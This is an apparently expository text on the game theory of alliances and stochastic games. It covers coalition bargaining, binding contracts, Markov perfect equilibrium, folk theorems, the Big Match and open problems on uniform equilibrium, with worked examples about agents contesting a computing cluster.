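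Everyone covered by a new agreement must consent to it. Heitzig considers two rules for ending one: either a single member can end it, or everyone in the outermost agreement that contains it must consent. Under both rules, ending an agreement also ends every larger agreement that contains it, because the ended agreement was a signatory to the larger one. Heitzig calls this the chain rule. For example, if agent 1 unilaterally cancels its deal with agent 2, the three-way agreement with agent 3 ends as well. The model does not cover cases where one agent withdraws and the other signatories keep the agreement.

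| Format | States with 3 and 4 agents | What it leaves out | Usual rule for ending an alliance | Those left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition structure | 5 and 15 | Overlapping alliances, terms | One member leaves | Stay together or split up, as the modeller decides |
| Network | 8 and 64 | Agreements among three or more, terms | Either agent cuts the tie | Keep their other ties |
| Nested agreements | 8 and 52 | Partly overlapping alliances, agreements that have ended | One member, or all | Lose every larger agreement around the one that ended |

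### Moves by coalitions

The network game gets stuck in the state with no ties because agents can act only one at a time. Konishi and Ray avoid this by letting coalitions move. For every state $s$ and coalition $C$, the modeller specifies the set $F_C(s)$ of states that $C$ can reach in one step. This set always includes $s$, because a coalition may choose not to act. In a network, the pair $\{1,2\}$ can add a tie between its members, and agent 1 alone can cut one of its ties. The same notation also covers states that record coalition structures or agreements.

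Each agent receives a payoff $r_i(s)$ that depends on the state. A process $p$ gives the probability $p(s,s')$ that play moves from $s$ to $s'$. It corresponds to $P_\sigma$ in the first section, because it combines the agents' behaviour with chance. Given the process, agent $i$'s values satisfy

$$V_i(s)=r_i(s)+\gamma_i\sum_{s'}p(s,s')\,V_i(s').$$

These values determine which moves make sense. A move from $s$ to $s'$ is profitable for $C$ if $V_i(s')\ge V_i(s)$ for every member $i$, and strictly profitable if every member gains. It is efficient for $C$ if the coalition has no other move that all its members prefer. A process is an equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

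- play moves to a new state only if the move is profitable and efficient for some coalition that can make it;
- if any coalition has a strictly profitable move, play leaves the current state, and at least one strictly profitable and efficient move has positive probability.

The definition is circular because the process determines the values and the values determine which moves the process may contain. Everyone therefore shares the same correct beliefs about what will happen next.

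Konishi and Ray prove that an equilibrium process exists whenever the number of states is finite. The proof takes an arbitrary process, calculates its values and revises the process. Where coalitions have strictly profitable and efficient moves, the revision gives each such move a probability proportional to the gain of the member who gains least. If several coalitions could make the same move, the revision uses the coalition whose smallest gain is largest. Where there are no such moves, the state may stay the same or change through any efficient move that leaves no member of the coalition worse off. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some process is among its own possible revisions, and such a process meets both conditions.

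### The link to the core

The core is an older test of whether an alliance will last. In the weak version, a state is in the core if no coalition could make all its members better off by acting alone. In the strong version, no coalition could make even one member better off without making another worse off. The test seems short-sighted because it ignores what other agents would do after the coalition acts.

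Konishi and Ray nevertheless find a close link between the core and the resting points of equilibrium processes when each coalition's possible payoffs depend only on its own members. If the agents are patient enough, every strong core state is the sole resting point of some equilibrium process without random moves. Conversely, if such a process always ends in the same state, that state is in the weak core. When there are several resting points, some can lie outside the core. The fish war does not meet the condition on payoffs, because an outsider's catch depends on whether the other agents are allied.

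One of Konishi and Ray's examples has three agents and these payoffs:

- all three together receive 2 each;
- agents 1 and 2 as a pair receive 3 each;
- agents 2 and 3 as a pair receive 4 and 1;
- agents in any other group, or alone, receive nothing.

The only core state is the alliance of agents 2 and 3. The three-way alliance is not in the core because agents 1 and 2 could both do better as a pair. But a patient agent 1 would not leave a lasting three-way alliance to form that pair, because agent 2 would soon abandon it for agent 3. The three-way alliance does end, as the core test predicts, but because agent 2 leaves alone. Agent 2 receives nothing for one period and then 4 in every period with agent 3, which is worthwhile if its discount factor is above 1/2.

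### When the moves have to be random

Some games have no equilibrium process without random moves. Suppose two of three agents can share the cluster at a time, and the third receives nothing. Agent 1 receives 1 in the pair $\{1,2\}$, as does agent 2 in $\{2,3\}$ and agent 3 in $\{3,1\}$. The other partner in each pair receives $a < 1$. The partner who receives $a$ can always form a new pair with the third agent and receive 1.

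In a version of this game, Konishi and Ray find a single equilibrium that treats the agents alike. If $a\le 1/(1+\gamma)$, the pair changes every period. If $a$ is larger, it changes with probability

$$\frac{(1-a)(1-\gamma)}{\gamma(2a-1)}.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$ the pair changes every period if $a$ is at most about 0.53. It changes with probability 0.22 if $a=0.6$ and 0.04 if $a=0.8$.

If the pair were certain to change every period, an agent that receives 0.6 would prefer to delay the next change, because moving up to 1 also brings forward the period in which it receives nothing. If it expected no further changes, it would move at once and receive 1 for ever. It is indifferent only when the probability of change is at an intermediate value. No alliance in this game lasts for ever, but a more equal split makes each one last longer.

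Play can also be random because several agents could move. In another of their examples, two agents receive 1 each per period under an agreement. If one breaks it, that agent receives −1 and the other −5 for one period, and afterwards both receive 0. Suppose one of them always breaks the agreement after a single period, and each is equally likely to do so. Each agent's value under the agreement is then

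$$1+\gamma\left(\tfrac12(-1)+\tfrac12(-5)\right)=1-3\gamma,$$

while breaking it first is worth −1. If $\gamma$ is at least 2/3, each agent prefers to break the agreement before the other does, so these beliefs are self-fulfilling. Keeping the agreement for ever is also an equilibrium, since neither agent can ever receive more than 1. Konishi and Ray prove that such a collapse can't happen if the agents have identical payoffs, share a discount factor and can jointly choose their actions.

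### Alliances that shift power

An alliance can change who makes the next decision as well as what the agents receive. In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008), each state has its own payoffs and its own winning coalitions, the sets of agents with the power to choose the next state. Any two winning coalitions in the same state have a member in common, so two opposing groups can't both have that power.

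Their main example is a ruling elite that must decide whether to give a middle class more rights. Here is the same problem for the cluster, with numbers that fit their assumptions. Agent 1 controls the cluster. In an alliance, agent 2 would invest in the cluster, which would benefit both agents, but agent 2 would also gain the power to decide what happens next.

| State | Agent 1 receives | Agent 2 receives | Who chooses the next state |
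|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 in control | 2 | 1 | Agent 1 |
| Alliance | 3 | 2 | Agent 2 |
| Agent 2 in control | 1 | 3 | Agent 2 |

If the alliance formed, agent 2 would take control in the next period and keep it. Forming the alliance is therefore worth $3+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ to agent 1, while refusing is worth $2/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.9$ these values are 12 and 20, so agent 1 refuses. It would accept only if $\gamma$ were below 1/2. Patience makes the outcome worse, since both agents would be better off in a lasting alliance. If agent 2 could commit to not taking control, the alliance would be worth 30 to agent 1.

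Acemoglu and colleagues show how to find the stable states when agents are patient. A state is stable if no winning coalition in it prefers another stable state. Agent 2's control is stable because agent 2 can't do better. The alliance is unstable because agent 2 can move to a stable state that it prefers. Agent 1's control is also stable, because the alliance would not last and the only stable alternative is worse for agent 1.

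The method requires that the agents' preferences over states don't form cycles. In their bargaining game, Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that every change has a cost. Under these conditions, the set of stable states depends little on who makes proposals and how the agents vote. They note that, by the same logic, a side at war may not make a concession that would benefit both sides if it would also change the future balance of power. This logic also gives a reason to doubt the idea, which they attribute to Riker, that the smallest coalition able to win will form. Such a coalition is usually unstable, because some of its members could then push out others.

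### Whether everyone ends up in one agreement

In Acemoglu and colleagues' example, a useful alliance never forms. Heitzig examines when agents with nested agreements reach an agreement that covers everyone, and whether it lasts. Heitzig assumes that the agents' total payoff is highest under such an agreement and that they can make side payments of any size. The members of a new agreement split the resulting change in their total payoff, and each gets a positive share.

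As in Konishi and Ray's framework, agents compare the values of states. A move must be worth at least as much to each agent whose consent it needs as what that agent expects from further negotiation. No subset of these agents may have a better alternative that they could bring about without the rest. Staying in the current state counts as an alternative for each agent separately.

Once the agents reach an agreement that covers everyone, it lasts, for every discount factor and under both rules for ending agreements. If ending it requires everyone's consent, all of them would have to gain, which is impossible because their total payoff is already at its maximum.

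A different argument applies if one member alone can end an agreement. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have a pair agreement and then sign a three-way agreement with agent 3. Cancelling only the three-way agreement would return all three to a state they valued less. Agent 1 could instead cancel the pair agreement, which by the chain rule would end both. But it could have reached the same result by cancelling the pair agreement before signing the larger one, so it would not have signed if it preferred that result.

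Whether the agents ever reach this agreement is harder to determine. Heitzig proves that they do in three cases:

- They care little about the future and every agreement benefits its members, so ending one is never worth the immediate loss.
- There are only three agents. To cycle, a pair would have to sign an agreement and one of its members would later have to cancel it, returning to the same state as before. That member can't gain in both directions. If one member can end an agreement, the proof also requires that certain values are not exactly tied.
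- Ending an agreement requires everyone's consent, and every agent prefers any agreement that covers everyone to any state without one.

In all other cases, agents can fail only by cycling forever through smaller agreements. Under an earlier definition of equilibrium, Heitzig found a four-agent example in which two pairs formed and dissolved in turn. The example is not an equilibrium under the current definition, and neither is any other cycle with a fixed order. Over a full cycle, an agent's value returns to where it started, so at some step it must fall or stay the same. At that step the agent would rather stay in the current state, and the agent's preferred option has some chance of happening in the model. Heitzig has neither found a cycle with random moves nor ruled one out.

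Patience makes this question harder too. The group's loss from one more period without full agreement is proportional to $1-\gamma$, so patient agents lose little by holding out for a better division. Faster negotiation has the same effect. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, $\gamma$ is about 0.95 if agents can change their agreements yearly and 0.9999 if they can change them daily. Heitzig points out that automated negotiators could reduce the interval to seconds. Heitzig leaves unsolved the most realistic case for such negotiators, in which $\gamma$ is close to 1, any member can end an agreement, and signatories divide only the gain in current payoffs.

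The signatories could instead divide the gain in their discounted long-term payoffs. Then, if every agreement leaves its signatories jointly no worse off in the long term, no agent ever gains by ending one, and $n$ agents reach full agreement in at most $n-1$ steps. Limits on side payments could stop play at a smaller agreement if some agents lose from full agreement and the others can't compensate them. But limits could also remove the payments that make smaller alliances attractive, so their overall effect is unclear.

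### From coalition moves to individual actions

In a stochastic game, agents choose actions, whereas in these models coalitions change the state directly. A bargaining procedure connects the two. Heitzig describes one in which each period begins with these steps:

1. Chance picks an agent, who proposes a move.
2. Any agent can propose a substitute that needs the consent only of agents whose consent the original also needs. It replaces the original if everyone whose consent it needs prefers it.
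3. The agents whose consent the remaining proposal needs vote on it. If all accept, the proposal determines the next state. Otherwise, they start again after a short delay.

As the delay shrinks to zero, the equilibria in stationary strategies meet all of Heitzig's conditions on moves, provided that the agents break ties suitably. The first proposal then passes without a substitute, and the delay never occurs.

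To write coalitional bargaining as a stochastic game in the strict sense, the modeller adds the current step and the pending proposal to the state, as in Kalandrakis's model of legislators. In a simple version with one proposal and one vote per period, a state might be "agents 1 and 2 allied, agent 3 proposes an alliance with agent 2". The coalition structure changes if agent 2 accepts and stays the same if it refuses. If the agents receive payoffs in only one of a period's two steps, a discount factor of $\sqrt{\gamma}$ per step keeps the discount factor between periods at $\gamma$.

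Different bargaining rules can produce different alliances, and an outside observer rarely knows which rules the agents follow. Konishi and Ray therefore specify only what each coalition can do. They do not specify how its members coordinate, which is a gap if the agents are separate programs that have to exchange offers.

### Does an alliance belong in the state?

The models above include alliances in the state because agreements are binding. Konishi and Ray interpret a period as the time for which an agreement binds its members. Many alliances are not binding, so a modeller needs a way to decide whether the state should record them. Maskin and Tirole (2001) provide a test called payoff relevance in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*. Roughly, the state should distinguish two histories only if they lead to different available actions or different payoffs from then on. In the notation of the first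 section, an alliance passes this test if it changes $A_i$, $r_i$ or $P$.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 decide each week whether to share their spare servers. If both share, each receives 3. If neither does, each receives 1. If only one shares, it receives 0 and the other receives 4.

Suppose first that the two agents promise to share. The promise doesn't change their available actions or payoffs the next week, so it fails the test. With only one state, stationary strategies can't respond to past play, and the only Markov perfect equilibrium is never to share. At $\gamma=0.9$, this equilibrium is worth 10 to each agent.

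The agents can still have a reason to keep the promise if their strategies depend on past play. Suppose each agent shares until one of them fails to, after which neither shares again. Keeping the promise is worth $3/(1-0.9)=30$, while breaking it is worth $4+0.9\times10=13$. The alliance is then part of the agents' strategies, as in the board game Diplomacy, whose rules record units and territory but not the players' promises.

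Now suppose the agents register a contract under which an agent that doesn't share must pay the other 2. If the other agent shares, sharing gives 3 and not sharing gives $4-2=2$. If the other agent doesn't share, sharing gives $0+2=2$ and not sharing gives 1, because the two penalties cancel out. Sharing is better either way, even for an agent that cares only about this week. Because the contract changes the payoffs, the state must record whether it is in force.

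The contract's effect depends on the rules for ending it. If an agent can cancel it after the other has committed to sharing but before the penalty applies, the contract is no stronger than a promise. If cancellation takes effect only in the following week, an agent can't avoid this week's penalty by cancelling. A model with binding agreements should therefore specify who can cancel an agreement and when the cancellation takes effect.

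A modeller could also record broken promises in the state, which would make the sharing strategy stationary, like agent 1's grudge in the first section. Sharing would then be a Markov perfect equilibrium worth 30 to each agent. But the agents' actions and payoffs would be the same as before, so the new result would come only from letting strategies depend on one more fact about the past. The test is designed to prevent this.

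The two treatments are easy to confuse in the cluster case. If the alliance between agents 1 and 2 automatically gives agent 2's jobs access to the cluster, the alliance passes the test. If each week agent 1 chooses whether to let those jobs run and agent 2 chooses whether to help defend the cluster, the alliance is only an expectation about their choices. In that case, the 15 states would shrink to three, one for each holder.

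Heitzig compares the two treatments for larger groups. Treating a coalition with a binding agreement as a single agent keeps the number of states finite and makes it possible to ask which alliances will form. If agents instead keep their promises because they fear punishment, their strategies can depend on the whole history, and patient agents usually have a wide range of possible equilibrium payoffs. But the binding treatment assumes that someone enforces the agreement, which Heitzig regards as its weakest point, because a software agent can always stop complying unless something outside the negotiation prevents it.

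Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, add formal contracts to a Markov game. A contract specifies payments between agents that depend on the state and on their actions. Agents accept the contract voluntarily, and the payments are then automatic. If $t_i(s,a)$ is the net payment to agent $i$, its payoff under the contract becomes $r_i(s,a)+t_i(s,a)$. The payments add up to zero, so they affect the total payoff only by changing what the agents do. The state includes the contract in force for the same reason that it includes the sharing contract above.

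They prove that if the agents can observe the full state and have a rich enough set of contracts to choose from, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises their total payoff. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each agent's strategy remains a best response to the others' after any history. The agents may still split this total unequally. In the server example, a contract can raise the two agents' total from 2 to 6 per week. If agent 1 can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, agent 2 will accept slightly more than the 1 it would receive without a contract, and agent 1 will keep nearly 5.

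## What equilibrium means and when one exists

An equilibrium, as defined in the first section, is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. Whether one exists depends on how many agents there are, how they weigh future payoffs and how much of the past they can base their strategies on. Shapley proved that one exists in the simplest case, two agents with opposed interests, and his proof also shows how to calculate it.

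### Shapley's iteration

Suppose agent 2 controls the cluster and agent 1 wants it. Each week agent 1 strikes or waits, while agent 2 guards the cluster or leaves it open. A strike on an open cluster gives agent 1 permanent control, worth 1 per week starting now. A strike on a guarded cluster fails, and agent 1 can never gain control afterward. If agent 2 guards while agent 1 waits, agent 2 uses up its reserves and must hand over the cluster permanently. If agent 2 leaves it open while agent 1 waits, agent 1 receives nothing and both face the same choice next week. Agent 2 loses whatever agent 1 gains. Renault (2015) solves a game with these payoffs in *Zero-sum Stochastic Games*.

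Shapley's method has four steps:

1. Guess a value for every state, for example 0.
2. For each state, write down a matrix game. Each cell contains the current payoff plus the discounted guess for the next state.
3. Solve each matrix game by finding the most that agent 1 can guarantee itself by randomising. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, agent 2 can hold agent 1 to exactly this amount.
4. Replace the guesses with these amounts and return to step 2.

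At $\gamma=0.9$ permanent control is worth 10, so only the value $V$ of the contested state is unknown. Its matrix is:

| | Agent 2 leaves it open | Agent 2 guards |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 waits | $0.9V$ | 10 |
| Agent 1 strikes | 10 | 0 |

If agent 1 waits with probability $q$, it expects $0.9Vq+10(1-q)$ against an open cluster and $10q$ against a guarded one. It guarantees itself the most by making the two equal, which gives $q=10/(20-0.9V)$ and a new value of $100/(20-0.9V)$. From an initial guess of 0, the next guesses are 5, 6.45, 7.05 and 7.32, and they approach 7.60. Agent 1 becomes more cautious as the guessed value of the contested state rises, waiting with probability 0.5 in the first round of the calculation and 0.76 in the solution.

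The method works in every finite game because each round shrinks the error. Suppose two sets of guesses differ by at most $d$ in any state. Corresponding cells of the two matrices then differ by at most $\gamma d$, because the guesses are multiplied by $\gamma$. The solutions also differ by at most $\gamma d$, since a mix that guarantees some amount in one matrix guarantees at most $\gamma d$ less in the other. Each round therefore reduces the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, a first guess of 0 is wrong by at most 10, and 66 rounds bring the error below 0.01, since $10\times0.9^{66}\approx0.0095$. In the example, the error roughly halves each round, faster than the guaranteed rate.

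Only one set of values stays the same from one round to the next. Agent 1 can guarantee these values by playing its optimal mix from the current state's matrix every week. Its payoff this week plus the discounted value of the next state averages at least $V(s)$, whatever agent 2 does. The same holds next week, and after $T$ weeks the part of the total that still depends on estimated values has a weight of only $\gamma^T$. Agent 2 can hold agent 1 to $V(s)$ in the same way. Both strategies are stationary, and neither agent could do better by remembering the past.

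### Equilibrium with many agents

Step 3 fails in a general-sum game. Each cell contains a payoff for every agent, and the matrix may have several equilibria with different payoffs. A tiny change in the guesses can also make the equilibrium payoffs jump, so errors need not shrink.

An equilibrium still exists. Fink and Takahashi proved independently in 1964 that discounted games with any number of agents have one, as Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, recounts. With finitely many states and actions, the strategies can be stationary, which makes them a Markov perfect equilibrium. Fink used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, as Konishi and Ray later did for coalitions. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* gives a proof that is easier to follow. Start from any stationary strategies and let $g_i(s,a_i)$ be what agent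 $i$ would gain by choosing $a_i$ once in state $s$ and then returning to its strategy, or zero if it would lose. Then revise every strategy at once:

$$\sigma_i'(a_i\mid s)=\frac{\sigma_i(a_i\mid s)+g_i(s,a_i)}{1+\sum_{b}g_i(s,b)}.$$

The revision makes profitable actions more likely. If an agent mixes two actions equally and switching to one of them would raise its payoff by 1, that action's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Since the revision is continuous, it leaves some set of strategies unchanged, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. No action can offer a gain in such a set. If one did, the denominator would exceed 1, and an action in use could keep its probability only if it too offered a gain. Every action in use would then beat the agent's average, which is impossible. In a discounted game, if no agent can gain by changing one action in any state, none can gain by changing any number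 of actions.

The proof shows that an equilibrium exists but not how to find one quickly, which is much harder. It also requires a finite number of states. If holdings are real numbers, a stationary equilibrium may not exist, although the fish war has one.

A game may also have several equilibria with different winners. Suppose nobody owns the cluster and two agents each decide whether to claim it. An agent that claims it alone keeps it for ever, which is worth 10. If both claim it, each loses 2 in the dispute and they face the same choice next week. If neither does, they also face the same choice next week. There are three stationary equilibria:

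- Agent 1 always claims and agent 2 never does, for values of 10 and 0.
- Agent 2 always claims and agent 1 never does, for values of 0 and 10.
- Each claims with probability 5/6, and both values are 0, because the expected cost of disputes uses up everything the cluster is worth.

The resources and rules are the same in all three equilibria, so who ends up with the cluster depends on what the agents expect of each other. A public coin toss could select one of the two peaceful equilibria, giving each agent an expected payoff of 5 before the toss, but the modeller has to add the coin toss to the game.

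### Strategies that remember the past

In the first section, agent 1 could betray agent 2 for an immediate gain, but its risk of losing the cluster that week rose from 0.2 to 0.6. The higher risk reduced the value of holding the cluster by about 0.97. Suppose instead that betrayal can bring a gain only once, and that agent 2 responds by withdrawing its support permanently. Agent 1 then faces the higher risk in every week that it holds the cluster, and the value of holding it falls from 5.14 to 2.60, a loss of about 2.5 instead of 0.97.

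Patience makes this threat much stronger. At $\gamma=0.99$, a permanent withdrawal lowers agent 1's discounted payoff by about 20, whereas a one-week withdrawal lowers it by only about 1.3. The threat is credible if supporting agent 1 lowers agent 2's own payoff and brings it nothing in return after a betrayal, because agent 2 then prefers to stop.

Folk theorems describe how much agents can achieve through threats like this one. The benchmark for each agent is its minmax payoff, the lowest average payoff the other agents can hold it to if they all act against it and it responds as well as it can. Multiplying discounted totals by $1-\gamma$ gives per-period averages that can be compared across games with different discount factors. For example, a total of 10 at $\gamma=0.9$ becomes an average of 1 per period.

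Dutta (1995) proved such a theorem for stochastic games in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*. The agents observe the state and all past actions, and the game has to meet three conditions:

- The long-run average payoffs that the agents can achieve together do not depend on the initial state.
- Each agent's minmax payoff in the long run does not depend on the initial state either.
- The achievable payoffs vary enough that the agents can reward or punish one of their number without doing the same to another.

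Any achievable combination of average payoffs that gives every agent more than its minmax payoff is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

In equilibrium, the agents start with a plan that yields these payoffs. If one departs from the plan, the others hold it to its minmax payoff long enough to cancel its gain. Punishing may lower the others' own payoffs, so they then move to a new plan that gives each of them more than it would have received by refusing to punish. An agent that refuses is punished next. The third condition makes these individual rewards possible.

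In *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*, Hörner, Sugaya, Takahashi and Vieille (2011) extended the result to agents who see the state but only a public signal of what the others did. The signals and changes of state together must give enough statistical evidence to tell one agent's deviation from another's. Their method also requires that the limit of the equilibrium payoffs not depend on the initial state. This holds in irreducible games, where play keeps returning to the same set of states whatever stationary strategies the agents use.

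If any two of three agents can take nearly everything from the third, all the minmax payoffs are low. The theorem then implies that patient agents can sustain an alliance of any pair or of all three, with almost any division of the proceeds. This explains how an alliance can last without a binding contract, but it doesn't help much in predicting which alliance will form.

### When losses are permanent

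Dutta's first two conditions are hard to meet when the state records holdings. If an agent that loses everything can never recover, what it can achieve depends on whether it has already lost. Games with this feature go back to Milnor and Shapley's games of survival. *Two-Player Stochastic Games I* describes these as games in which two agents start with some wealth and repeat a zero-sum game until one is ruined.

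The following example shows what permanent loss does to cooperation. Two agents share the cluster and receive 0.6 each per week. Either can strike, which means trying to expel the other. An agent that strikes alone receives 1 in every week that its rival is absent. If both strike, each wins with probability 1/2, but the damage reduces the winner's payoff to 0.8 per week, so each expects 0.4 per week.

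If expulsion lasts one week, the game is an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents can sustain sharing by threatening to strike in every later week, as long as the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 2/3. If expulsion is permanent, they can't sustain sharing for any $\gamma$, because an agent that strikes first receives 1 per week forever and its victim can't retaliate. Striking is better whatever the other agent does, so both strike in the first week, and each expects 0.4 instead of the 0.6 it would get from sharing.

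In between, suppose that an expelled agent returns each week with probability $\rho$ and that both agents strike whenever they meet again. Sharing can then last if

$$\gamma\ge\frac{2}{2+\rho}.$$

With $\rho=0.05$, $\gamma$ must be at least 0.976. Even a small chance of return makes cooperation possible, but only for very patient agents. The modeller's choice between permanent and long-lasting elimination therefore matters.

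A third agent can protect an alliance in a different way. Suppose three agents share the cluster for 0.45 each per week. An agent that strikes alone can expel one rival permanently and receives 0.8 that week. The two survivors then play the two-agent game with permanent expulsion, in which both strike and each expects a total of 4 at $\gamma=0.9$. The striker's total is $0.8+0.9\times4=4.4$, slightly less than the 4.5 it would get from sharing. The expelled agent can't punish the striker, but the fight that would follow between the survivors deters the first strike. The strategies are stationary because the state records which agents remain. As in the work of Acemoglu and colleagues, the three-agent arrangement is stable because the two-agent arrangement that would replace it is not.

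Without conditions like Dutta's, the set of equilibrium payoffs may not converge as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The lecture slides *Limit value in stochastic games* include a general-sum game where this set has no limit.

### The Big Match

A single irreversible move can also make stationary strategies useless in a zero-sum game. Gillette introduced the standard example, the Big Match, in 1957. In the cluster version, agent 1 again strikes or waits while agent 2 guards or leaves the cluster open, but this time only a strike ends the contest. Each week that agent 1 waits, it receives 1 if agent 2 guards, because guarding ties up agent 2's machines, and 0 if agent 2 leaves the cluster open.

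| | Agent 2 leaves it open | Agent 2 guards |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 waits | 0, and play continues | 1, and play continues |
| Agent 1 strikes | 1 for ever | 0 for ever |

In the discounted game, the value is 1/2 per week for every $\gamma$. Agent 2 achieves it by tossing a fair coin every week. Agent 1 achieves it by striking with probability

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma},$$

which is 1/11 at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 1/100 at $\gamma=0.99$. An agent that uses the first probability when its discount factor is really 0.99 can guarantee itself only 0.09 per week, because agent 2 can guard until a strike fails.

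If agent 1 cares about its average payoff over a very long time, no stationary strategy guarantees it more than 0. If it strikes with a fixed positive probability each week, agent 2 can guard every week until a strike fails, and agent 1 receives 0 from then on. If it never strikes, agent 2 can leave the cluster open forever, and agent 1 again receives 0.

Letting the probability depend on the date does not help either. If the weekly probabilities add up to infinity, a strike is certain to come eventually, and agent 2 can keep guarding. If they add up to a finite number, strikes become very unlikely after some date, so agent 2 can guard until then and leave the cluster open afterwards.

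Blackwell and Ferguson found a strategy in 1968 that uses the history. Let $m$ be the number of past weeks in which agent 2 guarded minus the number in which it left the cluster open, and choose a whole number $M$. Agent 1 strikes with probability

$$\frac{1}{(m+M+1)^2}.$$

When agent 2 has mostly guarded, agent 1 has earned well by waiting and strikes rarely. When agent 2 has mostly left the cluster open, agent 1 has earned little and becomes more likely to strike. Renault proves that over $T$ weeks the strategy guarantees an average of at least

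$$\frac{M}{2(M+1)}-\frac{M}{2T}.$$

With $M=9$, agent 1 strikes with probability 1/100 in the first week and with certainty when open weeks outnumber guarded ones by nine. Over 1,000 weeks it can count on at least 0.4455 per week. A larger $M$ brings the long-run guarantee closer to 1/2, but that guarantee takes more weeks to approach.

The count $m$ doesn't affect the available actions, payoffs or transitions, so Maskin and Tirole's test of payoff relevance would exclude it from the state, but agent 1 still needs it. The strategy also requires agent 1 to see what agent 2 did each week. Renault notes that if it can't, the long-run guarantee fails and the game no longer has a single long-run value, although the value for each fixed $\gamma$ is still 1/2.

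### Long-run averages with two agents

A discount factor is often hard to justify, especially if a period lasts seconds and the game may run for years. We can instead look for strategies that work well in all sufficiently long games and for all sufficiently patient agents. The game has uniform value $v$ if, for any small error $\varepsilon$, agent 1 has a strategy that guarantees at least $v-\varepsilon$ in this sense, and agent 2 has one that holds agent 1 to at most $v+\varepsilon$.

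The allowance for error is necessary. In the game that illustrated Shapley's method, the average value per week is $1/(1+\sqrt{1-\gamma})$, which is 0.76 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.91 at $\gamma=0.99$, and approaches 1 as $\gamma$ does. Agent 1 can guarantee a long-run average of $1-\varepsilon$ by striking with probability $\varepsilon$ every week. No strategy guarantees exactly 1, because any chance of striking risks hitting a guarded cluster, and an agent that never strikes may wait forever and gain nothing.

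Bewley and Kohlberg proved in 1976 that the discounted values of every finite zero-sum game approach a limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and that the average values approach the same limit as the game gets longer. Their result left open whether an agent needs a different strategy for each length or discount factor. Mertens and Neyman announced in *Stochastic games have a value* that every zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions has a uniform value, and they published the proof in 1981. This means that, for any margin of error, each player has a single strategy that guarantees the value to within that margin in every sufficiently long game and for every discount factor close enough to 1.

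In their strategy, the agent plays Shapley's optimal mix for the current state each week, using a discount factor that it adjusts according to its results. It becomes more patient if its latest payoff was high compared with the value of the state it has reached, and gives more weight to the near future if the payoff was low. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) explains that such a strategy is also nearly optimal for an agent that judges an endless game by the lowest level to which its running average payoff keeps returning.

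Neyman has since applied the same idea to agents that don't know their time preferences exactly. He allows any weights on future payoffs, as long as the weights never increase over time. In a finite zero-sum game, one strategy can be nearly optimal for all sets of weights that are close enough to each other, and its payoff hardly varies among them. The strategy may have to use the history, as the Big Match suggests, but in irreducible games and games in which only one agent at a time has a choice, it needs only the current state and the date.

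The corresponding concept for general-sum games is a uniform equilibrium, a set of strategies that is nearly an equilibrium in every sufficiently long game and for all sufficiently patient agents, with nearly the same average payoffs in all these cases. Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-agent game has such equilibria, however small the permitted error.

### What is unproved for three or more agents

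Nobody knows whether every finite game with three or more agents has a uniform equilibrium. A paper by Abraham Neyman, dated July 2026, still describes the question as open. Neyman also contributed it to a list of open problems in game theory, with a prize of a meal in any restaurant in the world for a counterexample, or the meal and transport to the restaurant for a proof that the equilibrium always exists.

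A game studied by Flesch and colleagues shows why a third agent complicates equilibrium. Three agents are in a joint venture that pays nothing while it lasts, and any of them can end it by quitting. If agent 1 quits alone, agents 1, 2 and 3 receive 1, 3 and 0 respectively. They receive 0, 1 and 3 if agent 2 quits alone, and 3, 0 and 1 if agent 3 does. If two or more quit together, the payoffs add up to at most 2. Each agent therefore wants one partner to quit and fears that the other will.

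The game has no stationary equilibrium when the agents don't discount the future. For example, if only agent 1 ever quits, agent 3 gets 0 and would rather quit itself for 1. But the agents can take turns, with agent 1 quitting with probability 1/2 in the first period, agent 2 in the second and agent 3 in the third, after which the cycle repeats. Solan checks in *Uniform Equilibrium* that this is an equilibrium with expected payoffs of 1, 2 and 1. Agent 1 expects 1 whether or not it quits in the first period, so it is willing to randomise. Agent 2 expects 2 if it waits in the first period and only 1/2 if it quits.

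Solan used cycles like this one to prove that every three-agent absorbing game has a uniform equilibrium payoff. An absorbing game has only one state that play can leave. Absorbing games with any number of agents also have a uniform equilibrium payoff if the agents form two fixed alliances and the members of each alliance have identical payoffs. The three-agent result does not cover all three-agent games, because these may have many states that play can leave.

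In most of these proofs, the agents stay close to a stationary plan and use statistical tests to check whether the others are randomising as agreed. The first agent to fail a test receives its minmax payoff from then on. Solan and Vieille found a four-agent game in which no equilibrium has this form, so a general proof would need another method. *The challenge of non-zero-sum stochastic games* (Simon, 2016) discusses the obstacles to both a proof and a counterexample.

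Irreducible games, by contrast, have stationary equilibria for average payoffs with any number of agents. Thuijsman (2015) states in *Evolutionary Stochastic Games* that if two agents in such a game are interchangeable, they have a stationary equilibrium in which both use the same strategy. He also gives an example with interchangeable agents that has no such equilibrium, because permanent losses keep the game from being irreducible.

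*Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (Solan and Vieille, 2025) solves a further special case among games that pay nothing until they end and then pay every agent a positive amount. The paper links two joint actions that keep the game going if they differ in only one agent's action, which divides these joint actions into connected groups. Its theorem applies if every group contains a joint action from which two or more agents could end the game by changing their actions together, although none of them could end it alone. An alliance that ends only when two partners both agree to end it meets this condition, but one that any partner can end alone, like the three-agent game above, does not.

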